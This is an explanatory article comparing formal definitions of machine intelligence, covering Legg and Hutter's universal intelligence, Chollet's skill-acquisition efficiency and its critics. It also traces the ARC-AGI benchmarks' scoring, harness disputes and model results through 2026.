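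### Negative scores

In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) extended the measure to environments that can punish agents with negative rewards. They proved that on some reference machines, scores are symmetric around zero. On such a machine, each environment is as simple as its mirror image, which gives the same rewards with the opposite sign. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves identically in both, so its gains in one cancel its losses in the other and its total score is 0. An agent that reliably seeks out punishment gets a negative score.

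This gives the scale a meaningful zero, which the original lacked. Legg and Veness had used the same idea when they reversed the rewards of half their programs. Alexander and Hutter also considered taking the absolute value of the score, which would treat an agent expert at avoiding reward as highly intelligent.

The symmetry doesn't settle which machine to use, because one can still swap the complexities of two environments as long as one also swaps those of their mirror images. It also makes clear how much the score depends on rewards, since a brilliant agent that pursued its own goals and ignored the tester's rewards would score the same as one that acted at random.

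### Testing a language model

None of these studies gives a score for a large language model. Legg and Veness's agents and Q-learning are small programs that start each environment with no knowledge and learn only from the rewards they receive.

A language model could take the AIQ test in principle, since it can read numbers and reply with an action, but the full test would require a billion decisions, with 100,000 rounds in each of 10,000 sampled programs. At one second per decision, a single copy of a model would need about 32 years. Shorter runs would save time, but MC-AIXI's fall in the ranking shows that run length can change which agent looks best.

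The tester would also have to decide how to present the game. According to *On the universality of cognitive tests*, a universal test should keep the task identical and adapt only the interface to each subject. For a language model, the interface includes the prompt, and explaining there how the environments work might raise the score considerably without any change to the model.

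## How does Chollet's definition of intelligence work?

Universal intelligence depends only on the rewards an agent collects. An agent that taught itself chess gets the same score as one that plays equally well using a strategy its programmers wrote, as long as both earn the same rewards. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that a definition should distinguish between them. His own definition accounts for how much a system knew at the start and how much experience it needed to perform well.

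### How developers can buy skill

Chollet complained that AI researchers kept measuring skill at particular tasks, such as board games and video games, and treating the result as a measure of intelligence. Developers can raise a system's skill at one task almost indefinitely by building in more knowledge or supplying more training data, without making the system any better at learning. *ARC-AGI Series*, a web page from ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run tests based on his ideas, calls this "buying" skill.

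One of his examples was OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level found within days ways to beat it reliably.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used more general abilities to learn it. A chess program may have no such abilities.

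*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) adds that skill can replace intelligence wherever a developer knows all the conditions in advance. A system needs intelligence only for conditions that nobody prepared it for, which arise constantly in everyday life.

### Why Chollet tied intelligence to human tasks

Legg and Hutter included every computable environment in their measure. Chollet argued that no system is intelligent in such a universal sense, and that a definition has to name the tasks it covers. He based this partly on the No Free Lunch theorem, which doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure.

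Chollet's examples from human ability are more convincing. People are good at two-dimensional puzzles, worse at three-dimensional ones and nearly unable to solve four-dimensional ones. They can find a nearly shortest route through dozens of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Human intelligence therefore looks general only when judged on the tasks that humans usually face.

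Pfister and Jud describe the underlying trade-off between efficiency and generality. An algorithm can beat others on some set of problems only if its design reflects assumptions about those problems. Adding assumptions makes it more efficient on problems that fit them but worse on the rest.

Chen quotes Chollet's conclusion that AI research should aim for "a specifically human-like form of intelligence", and objects that this makes the definition human-centred. Chen is right, and the definition does not provide the single scale for people, flies and robots that Legg and Hutter hoped for. But Leike and Hutter's results on reference machines suggest that universal intelligence is not neutral either.

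### Tasks, systems and skill programs

Chollet's formal set-up has three parts: a task, an intelligent system and a skill program. The task presents situations, scores the responses and may give feedback. In chess, a situation is a position on the board and a response is a move.

The intelligent system writes a skill program, and only that program responds to the task directly. For example, a training algorithm (the intelligent system) might produce a neural network (the skill program) that plays one particular game.

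In the training phase, the task presents a situation, the current skill program responds, and the task gives feedback. The system uses this feedback to update itself and write a new skill program, and the cycle repeats until the task ends the training. Chollet calls the sequence of situations, responses and feedback a curriculum.

In the evaluation phase, the last skill program responds to new situations without any further input from the system that generated it, though it may have a working memory. Its skill is its average total score over all possible evaluations, and it solves a task if its skill reaches the threshold set for that task.

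Chollet's definition attributes skill to the program and intelligence to whatever produced it. Block's lookup table would be a skill program, and the programmers who filled it in would get the credit for its conversation, which is close to Block's own conclusion.

### Priors, experience and generalization difficulty

Chollet measures priors, experience and generalization difficulty with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Let S be the shortest skill program that solves a task. K(S) is its complexity, and K(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S from input x. If x contains most of S, K(S | x) is small.

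Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training:

P = [K(S) − K(S | I₀)] / K(S)

where I₀ is the system in its initial state. Only relevant information counts, so a system that has memorised an encyclopedia has no priors for a task that the encyclopedia doesn't help with.

Experience is the relevant new information in the training data. At each step t, the system is in state Iₜ and receives data dₜ, and

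E = (1 / K(S)) × Σₜ [K(S | Iₜ) − K(S | Iₜ, dₜ)].

Chollet's definition measures experience by how much relevant information a system receives that it hasn't already learned, rather than by hours of practice. If the system fails to learn something and receives it again, the information counts a second time.

Generalization difficulty measures how far the evaluation goes beyond what the training teaches:

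GD = K(S | R, I₀) / K(S)

where R is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. GD is the share of the solution that someone would still have to write if they had both R and the initial system. It is 0 if R also solves the evaluation, and close to 1 if R and the initial system are almost no help.

Chollet first gives a simpler version of GD without I₀. He adds I₀ because a situation can be new to a system but familiar to its developers, who may have built in a response. He calls the ability to handle situations that are new to both "developer-aware generalization".

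### The full formula and a small example

The full expression combines these quantities for each task and then averages over tasks:

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

For each task, θ is the required skill level and ω is the value that the user of the definition places on reaching it. The sum covers every curriculum C after which the system reaches θ, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum. A system that never reaches θ scores zero for the task.

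The fraction makes this a measure of efficiency. Its denominator, P + E, is all the relevant information the system started with or received. Its numerator is larger for tasks whose evaluation goes further beyond their training.

Suppose there is only one task and one curriculum, and that ω × θ equals 1. Three systems all solve the task.

| System | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
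|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5 |
| Solution built in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 / 1 = 0 |

If the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, the fast learner starts with 200 bits of it and gets another 400 from training. The slow learner also starts with 200 but receives 1,000, more than the 800 it was missing, because it needs some of the information repeated. The third system already contains the solution, so it has nothing to generalize and scores 0, however well it performs.

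Scores can exceed 1. A learner facing the same difficulty but with priors and experience of only 0.1 each would score 3.

The formula counts information and leaves out computing time, energy and risk. Chollet said these could be added but thought efficient use of information was the most useful target for research at the time. For a test built from small games, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) instead combines data, time, computing and risk into one quantity, the number of actions a player takes, and describes this as an "opinionated decision".

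### What Chollet claimed for the definition

Chollet wrote that many definitions of intelligence could be valid in different contexts and that his was not "meant to achieve broad consensus". He cited the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful.

The machine-learning researcher Robert Lange called Chollet's paper a "64 page gold mine" in *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)* (2020). He suggested that researchers might one day use the measure directly as an optimisation objective, "if life was smoothly differentiable".

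Chollet also thought that fully quantifying a system's priors was impractical, so he recommended comparing only systems that start with similar priors. If two systems also have the same training on the same tasks, the only thing left to compare is the skill they reach, which an ordinary test can measure. Chollet used this reasoning to develop a benchmark that anyone can run, since nobody can compute his formula.

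Chollet published the benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in the same paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

### Core Knowledge

To give people and machines similar priors, a test designer has to decide which human priors to allow. Chollet divided the innate ones into three groups. Reflexes and other low-level ways of sensing and moving are too specific to matter for AI. Learning strategies are part of intelligence itself, so a test shouldn't cancel them out. The third group is knowledge, which a test should control for.

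For the list of innate knowledge he turned to Core Knowledge, a theory by the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. It holds that people are born with a few basic systems of knowledge or acquire them very early. Chollet's version has four parts:

- objects hold together, persist when out of sight and affect one another by contact
- some objects are agents that pursue goals
- small numbers can be counted, compared, added and subtracted
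- space has basic geometry, such as distance, symmetry, and inside and outside

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) states that children typically have this knowledge before age four and that all humans share it. ARC Prize gives the example of a test in written English, which would disadvantage any AI without extensive training on text and any person who didn't know English. *ARC-AGI-3* also excludes numerals, letters, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

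A developer who wants to give a machine exactly the priors Chollet permits has neither a complete list of them nor a reliable way to encode them. Pfister and Jud point out that several ARC puzzles depend on logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT, which Chollet didn't mention. They also ask how far one may go in deriving new concepts from the permitted ones. Addition, for example, leads to multiplication, which some puzzles use, and then to division and prime numbers, which few four-year-olds know. Lange, who tried the puzzles himself, found that core knowledge was also hard to encode in a program.

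### Terms that nobody can compute

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich admired Chollet's article but found its mathematics unconvincing. He noted that Chollet proves no theorems with the mathematics and that it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute.

Gurevich shows that no computable function approximates Kolmogorov complexity to within a fixed error for all strings. A search can find upper limits, but calculating priors and experience requires subtracting one complexity from another, and two upper limits don't give a reliable estimate of the difference. Measuring how much of the shortest solution, S, a system contains would also require finding S first.

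Gurevich's other objection concerns the reference machine. Changing the machine shifts complexities by at most a constant, but Chollet's terms are ratios, and a constant can change a ratio greatly. Suppose that on one machine the numerator of generalization difficulty (GD) is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits. GD is then 0.01, so the task has almost no generalization difficulty. If a second machine adds a million bits to both, GD for the same task becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, which is almost 1, the maximum.

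That second machine would be an unreasonable choice, and Gurevich agrees that one could settle on a carefully chosen language instead. But even moderate differences between languages can change GD considerably, because the solutions to small puzzles are short. If a solution takes 1,000 bits, 100 of which are missing from the training solution, GD is 0.1. Adding 500 bits to both numbers, which is within the range Kolmogorov thought reasonable, raises GD to 0.4.

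Gurevich doesn't regard any of this as fatal, because he doesn't think Chollet's approach rests on the mathematics. He sees the mathematics as inspiration and concise notation. That is a fair defence of the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency, but with it he concedes that the formula doesn't yet give each system the definite score that a formal definition should.

### Who sets the task values

Even with a fixed machine and unlimited computing power, users of the formula would have to choose the tasks and their values, ω. If one system learns languages efficiently and another learns spatial puzzles efficiently, the values determine which is more intelligent.

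Chollet openly accepted this and called the value function the subjective frame of reference of his definition. Legg and Hutter's weights also depend on a choice, but it is hidden in the reference machine, and few people could say which environments a given machine weights more heavily. Chollet's choice is easier to argue about because it is explicit. However, he published no list of values, so two laboratories could choose different ones, apply the same formula to the same systems and correctly report opposite rankings.

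### The conflict with Occam's razor

Legg and Hutter regarded the ability to use Occam's razor as an important part of intelligence, but Chollet's formula gives a score of 0 for some of its clearest uses. In Legg and Hutter's example from intelligence tests, the simplest rule behind 2, 4, 6, 8 also gives the expected next number, 10. The shortest program that fits the training examples therefore solves the evaluation, so generalization difficulty (GD) is 0, which makes the score 0.

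Chollet anticipated that this would seem counter-intuitive and explained that the shortest program for past situations leaves out everything it didn't need for them, including information that might be useful later. Suppose a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". A very short program fits both by answering "true" for every positive number, but it fails if the next point is −0.1 with the label "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels the new point correctly.

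The example shows that the shortest program can fail, but it doesn't show that the longer one is generally better. If the label of −0.1 had been "false", the short program would have been right and the longer one wrong.

Chollet's own puzzles make this difficulty more serious. Pfister and Jud describe an ARC task as a search for the simplest rule that explains the example grids. Chollet and colleagues gave a prize to CompressARC, a tiny neural network that starts with no training and solved 20% of one set of ARC puzzles by looking for a short description of each. A defender could say that the shortest program for three example grids might rely on an accident, such as all three being the same size, in which case GD would be slightly above 0. Nobody knows how often this happens, because nobody can compute GD for a real puzzle.

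Another problem is that GD compares programs but doesn't account for how hard they are to find. Suppose a code-breaker studies many intercepted messages, works out the cipher and can then read every new message. If the cipher's rule is the shortest program that decodes the messages already studied, the task has no generalization difficulty and the code-breaker gets no credit, even though most people would call working out the cipher a clear case of intelligence.

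### Whether learning efficiency is intelligence

Chen doubts that efficient learning is what people mean by intelligence. He cites research showing that children learn better than adults, which would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chollet's formula adds to the problem by counting whatever an adult already knows about a task as priors, which lowers the score. But an adult would probably need fewer examples than a four-year-old to learn some things, such as a new card game.

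Chen also argues that the definition would rank machines far above humans because machines can memorise hundreds of thousands of data points quickly. This misreads Chollet, whose formula measures how much information a system needs, not how fast the system absorbs it. A machine that needs hundreds of thousands of examples where a person needs three would score lower than the person.

His point about learning curves is stronger. Suppose student A reaches 90% on a test after 10 lessons and 95% after 40, while student B reaches 90% after 15 lessons and 95% after 20. A is the more efficient learner if the threshold is 90%, but B is if it is 95%. The formula handles both cases but doesn't specify which threshold to use.

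*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) proposes a definition that doesn't require an intelligent system to be able to learn. Under this definition, a language model that correctly answers a certain kind of problem is intelligent in that domain, even if its parameters are frozen and it can't learn. The paper describes measures like Chollet's as assessing a separate but crucial dimension of intelligence. Chollet would call the frozen model a skill program. The disagreement is partly about words, but everyday use doesn't clearly favour Chollet, since people call someone intelligent for what they can already work out.

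Gurevich finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. He also asked about Chollet's definition in a conversation with Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner who has proposed a formal model of "educability". Valiant granted that Chollet has a model but asked which real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. He thought it would be difficult to show that any model fits the ordinary concept of intelligence well.

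*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the concern that the definition is too narrow, because it may end up measuring aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. This objection is stronger against ARC than against the formula, whose scope can include any tasks. In practice the two are hard to separate, since people usually apply the definition through ARC and its successors.

### The priors of a pretrained model

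Chollet published his definition in 2019, before companies began to train language models on a large part of the internet. His formula requires separating the knowledge a system had before it was given a task from what it learned afterwards. With such a language model, the choice of where to separate them can drastically change the score.

Suppose pretraining has given a model 90% of the solution to some task and a few examples supply the rest. If the intelligent system is the trained model, its priors are 0.9 and its experience is 0.1. Its generalization difficulty can't exceed 0.1, because only a tenth of the solution is missing, so its score can't exceed 0.1 either. If the intelligent system is the training algorithm, which starts with no information about the task, its priors are 0 and its experience is 1.0. Its generalization difficulty and score could then each be anything up to 1.

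Researchers who use the definition often avoid the question. *PotARCin* (2026), which tests whether models can reuse the rules they infer from ARC puzzles, counts only a puzzle's example grids as experience and sets longer-term training aside. This makes the experience term easy to apply, but it treats what the model learned in pretraining as if it had required no experience.

Core Knowledge doesn't solve this problem, because it sets a minimum for a solver's prior knowledge and can't prevent a model from having more. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model received grids of numbers, and the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model had learned a good deal about ARC in training. The model therefore had more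 prior knowledge of the puzzles than Core Knowledge includes, but one correct colour code isn't enough to measure the difference.

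## What happened to the ARC-AGI tests that grew out of Chollet's definition?

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula, so Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation based ARC-AGI scores on things they could observe. They counted puzzles solved in the first two versions and moves made in the third. AI systems have gone from low scores to high ones on all three.

### From the formula to a score

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) score a system by the percentage of coloured-grid puzzles it solves, and measure none of the quantities in the formula. Chollet relied on the puzzles' design to keep priors and experience roughly equal across solvers. Every solver gets the same few examples, each puzzle has its own rule, and solving it should require only Core Knowledge.

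ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, has small games in place of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs, because a player who works out the game quickly wastes few moves. For each level, *ARC-AGI-3* gives the formula

level score = (h / a)²

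where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is a human baseline. Thinking costs nothing, since only moves in the game count as actions.

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions. An AI that takes 20 actions scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 actions scores (10/100)², or 1%. Without the squaring, they would score 50% and 10%, which the foundation thought too generous to trial and error. The 1% example comes from the foundation's paper, but no model could get that score for a level on the official leaderboard. To save money, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so they would stop the slower AI after 50 actions and it would get nothing for the level.

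The foundation seems to have changed two details of the scoring within a month of the launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and a level score could not exceed 100%. The 20 April version of the foundation's paper instead uses the upper median of the players who completed the level, such as the third-best of five, and gives extra credit for beating that baseline. The paper's text caps a level score at 115%, but its formula applies the 1.15 cap before squaring, which allows about 132%. A whole game still can't score more than 100%, but extra credit on one level can make up for inefficient play on another.

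These details can change a score considerably. Later levels have more weight, so in a game with five levels the last one counts for 5/15 of the score and the first for 1/15. An AI might complete the first four levels with a fifth fewer actions than the baseline, then take 50 actions on the last level, where the baseline is 40. Its score for the game would be 88% if level scores are capped at 100%, 98% if they are capped at 115%, and 100% if they are capped at 132%. Moving the baseline from the second-best player to the median one would raise the two lower figures.

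The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games describes people as a group. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test if at least two of them finished every level. People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline. An AI that finishes every game has therefore done better than many of the people who tried them.

The foundation came closest to Chollet's mathematics when it checked the games for repetition. Its developers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This is a rough, practical use of the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity, applied to the games rather than to the systems that play them.

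### The puzzle tests from 2020 to 2026

ARC-AGI-1 was difficult for AI for about five years. The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved roughly 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Most leading systems over the next three years worked similarly. In 2024 the foundation offered more than $1 million in prizes, and the best result rose to 53.5%. The breakthrough was test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on a puzzle's own examples before the model answers.

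On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough high score" by o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's spending limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. Competition entries had to run on a tiny fraction of that budget, so their scores aren't directly comparable with o3's.

The foundation regards this jump as its tests' main achievement. Developers had spent five years training larger language models on more text, which raised scores on most benchmarks but hardly helped on ARC-AGI-1. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose once models began to reason through each new puzzle. The foundation claims that no other benchmark at the time identified this change so precisely. That is a good reason to think the test detected something other tests missed, whether or not one calls it intelligence.

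ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules harder, for example by requiring several steps in sequence. People need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, up from 30 in ARC-AGI-1. In the 2025 competition, 1,455 teams took part. Chollet and colleagues report that the best entry scored 24%, below the 85% required for the grand prize, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle.

Four teams passed that mark a year later. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the researcher Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the same figure and adds that the system used open-source AI and had no internet access. The foundation announced the results on 4 December 2026, twenty-one months after it introduced the test.

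### The games from March to December 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started much lower. In the foundation's April table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, and the best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. In a preview competition the previous summer, a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen had scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It succeeded in large part by trying a great many moves, which the squared formula penalizes.

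The next models did no better. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation examined 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. In one game, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its sixth step that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never realized that it had to combine them to copy a picture. GPT-5.5 mistook a different game for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory. These records are more informative than a score near zero because they show that the models noticed what individual actions did but failed to form a correct idea of the whole game.

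Scores then rose very quickly. The table shows results with the foundation's standard harness and, where available, with settings from the developer that let the model keep its reasoning between moves.

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
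| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal, who adds that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%.

Competition entries, which have to be open source and run offline, also improved. In June, the company Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first interim award with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs won the full competition in December with 72.56%, 1.40 points ahead of Yi-Chia Chen's system. Nobody has yet claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

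### The model or the model with its software

The gap between the table's two columns led to a public dispute about what the test should measure. A language model can use material from earlier requests only if the software around it sends that material back. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning after every move. The other setup, which the foundation calls a Provider Adapter, preserves that reasoning and condenses older material when a game runs long.

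OpenAI raised the issue after Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 30.2% to 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. It ran Sol again with two settings from its own API and got 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in reply, ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He granted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

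The foundation therefore published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for $26,098 with the standard harness and 99.9% for $18,817 with the adapter. In the standard harness, more reasoning raised the model's score and lowered its cost, because it finished games in fewer moves. At medium reasoning effort, it scored 38.6% and cost $48,090.

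TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". It also correctly criticized the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which come from different harnesses. But its title overstates the harness's effect. Sol scored 38.3% with similar settings, so most of the rise to 99.9% must come from the model. With the standard harness, switching from Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. Both the model and the software affect the scores, and neither column isolates the model completely.

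The adapter is fairer for comparing a model with people, because people playing these games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, while a model in the standard harness is more like someone who has to reread a notebook before every move. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies.

A harness built for the games themselves raises a more serious problem. Researchers at Duke University had built one around three of the public games, with tools that let a model search its record of past moves by writing code. In a variant of another game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In a further game, the model scored 0.0% with and without it. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the harness carried over unevenly, though the foundation concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. Nvidia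 later built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, according to TNW.

Under Chollet's definition, a harness that contains strategies for the games already holds part of the solution, which counts as priors and should lower the score for intelligence. A general memory holds almost none of the solution, so adding one shouldn't count against the system. This supports the distinction Chollet drew in his reply to OpenAI. But built-in strategies raise an ARC-AGI-3 score instead of lowering it, so the foundation has to judge which harnesses are acceptable and leave the others off its official leaderboard.

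### Training on similar puzzles

Developers can also put knowledge into the model itself. The official puzzles are private, so a model can't memorize the answers. But a developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, have it solve them, check the solutions by computer and train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the model would have practised nearly every kind of puzzle. The foundation believes something like this happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally".

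Its published evidence for this is that Gemini 3 used the colour code without being told it. The competitions provide clearer evidence that practice works. The 2025 winning team trained a fairly small model on puzzles the team had generated, and nobody considered this cheating.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes an even more specialized system. It has 75 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model, and learned only from ARC data. Its designers built in the two-dimensional layout of the grids and added altered copies of the training examples. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. The system solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, close to o3's result on a different set, and scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

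The system needed far less data than a large language model, so Chollet could argue that it was efficient, but much of its skill came from people who knew what kind of puzzle it would face. In Chollet's terms, those people supplied priors, and the percentage of puzzles solved isn't adjusted for them. Developers can therefore give a system a good deal of its skill on at least the first version of the test, which Chollet designed to prevent this.

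The foundation tried to prevent this with ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for every private one, but ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics. Developers can still invent their own games in the same format and train on those, which the foundation calls domain-specific overfitting. It's impossible to tell from Astra's score alone whether OpenAI did this.

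Chollet has described rising scores in two ways. Around the launch, he said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. But in a February 2026 post, quoted in a forum discussion involving the user intenex, he expected saturation in "about one year" and warned that scores would rise fast if large laboratories targeted the test "like they did for ARC-2". If targeted training can raise scores quickly, a quick rise is weak evidence of general progress until someone rules that training out.

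### Whether Astra's score means high intelligence

Astra's result is the best argument for treating an ARC-AGI score as a measure of intelligence in Chollet's sense. In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Both Astra and the human testers were seeing the games for the first time. If actions are a reasonable measure of experience, Astra learned these games from less experience than most people needed.

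How Astra played also counts in its favour. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact models of how they worked, wrote the mechanics down as logical rules, and invented a shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. This is close to what the designers wanted the games to require, and very different from GPT-5.5 mistaking a new game for Breakout. Blind search is therefore an unlikely explanation for the score, but we don't know whether Astra discovered this method on the spot or had practised it on thousands of similar games.

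That uncertainty matters because the test score, unlike Chollet's formula, doesn't adjust for priors. A person and a model that finish a game in the same number of moves get the same score, even if the model started with nine-tenths of what it needed to know and the person with one-tenth. Chollet had recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, but a language model trained on a large part of the internet has very different priors from an untrained human player.

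The test also doesn't count computation. A player who imagines 10,000 possible moves before making one has used a single action. Chollet's formula ignores computing time too, but the foundation has since taken a broader view of efficiency. Its *Leaderboard* describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources" and plots cost beside score, though cost doesn't affect the score itself.

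By that broader standard, people still have a large advantage. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. The foundation paid its human players $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game solved. That is between $13 and $21 per game, so Astra cost roughly 20 times as much. The foundation also calculated that the electricity equivalent of a human brain's energy use comes to less than a tenth of a cent per game. Comparing Astra's cost with that figure is less fair and overstates people's advantage, because it sets the price of a commercial service against the cost of energy alone.

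The games are also a narrow sample of what people can learn. They have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". A high score could support at most a claim about games of this kind.

OpenAI and the foundation drew different conclusions from the same result. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The foundation called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not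 prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its criteria after the fact.

### A moving target and ARC-AGI-4

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its tests are supposed to measure the gap between current AI and that ability. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this gap "definitionally a moving target", so a harder version replaces each test once AI systems do well on it.

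This is a sensible way to direct research, since developers can't learn what to improve from a test that every model passes. It is less suitable for measuring intelligence. Each version has its own tasks, and the third has its own scoring rule, so nobody can use the scores to say how much more intelligent a 2026 model is than a 2020 program. The foundation also chooses new tasks partly because current AI fails at them, so the gap between people and machines on a new version reflects that choice as well as their general abilities.

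The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will concern the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require creating new ideas, not just applying known ones. In September the foundation was already considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.

These abilities are further from the 2019 definition than anything in the earlier versions. Chollet defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns tasks that someone else has set, while an inventor often has to decide what the task is. The human baseline may also be harder to establish. The foundation could recruit members of the public and confirm within 90 minutes that they could solve its games, but most people seldom produce an idea that nobody has had before.

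## Which definitions do AI researchers, companies and governments use?

Researchers still cite, test and argue about all three proposals, but companies and governments base almost no decisions on them. When companies and governments need a definition, they usually write their own, most often of AGI, or use something easier to measure, such as computing operations or revenue.

### Uptake of the three proposals

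The table covers the four kinds of uptake. The citation figures are rough totals from Google Scholar in 2025.

| | Imitation game | Universal intelligence (Υ) | Skill-acquisition efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing | Well over ten thousand | Roughly a thousand | Roughly a thousand |
| Proving results | Very little | A small but continuing body of theory | Almost nothing |
| Measuring | Many experiments under differing rules | A few experiments with small programs | None with the formula, many with ARC-AGI |
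| Basing decisions | Contest prizes | No known case | Prize money, through ARC-AGI |

People have tested real systems with the imitation game more often than with either of the other definitions. But research teams have used different time limits, judges and pass marks, so their results aren't directly comparable.

The best-known practical test related to the game is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues coined the name in the early 2000s as an acronym for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Websites admit or refuse visitors based on the result. However, the judge is a computer, and failing isn't taken to mean that a visitor can't think.

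Universal intelligence has the strongest record in theoretical research. Ben Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) replaces Legg and Hutter's weights with ones that reflect the environments and goals an agent is likely to meet. It also gives a second version that accounts for the computing resources the agent uses. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) rewrites the measure for an agent that is part of its environment, so that the environment can alter or destroy the agent. Leike and Hutter also proved theorems about Υ concerning reference machines, and Alexander and Hutter proved others concerning negative scores.

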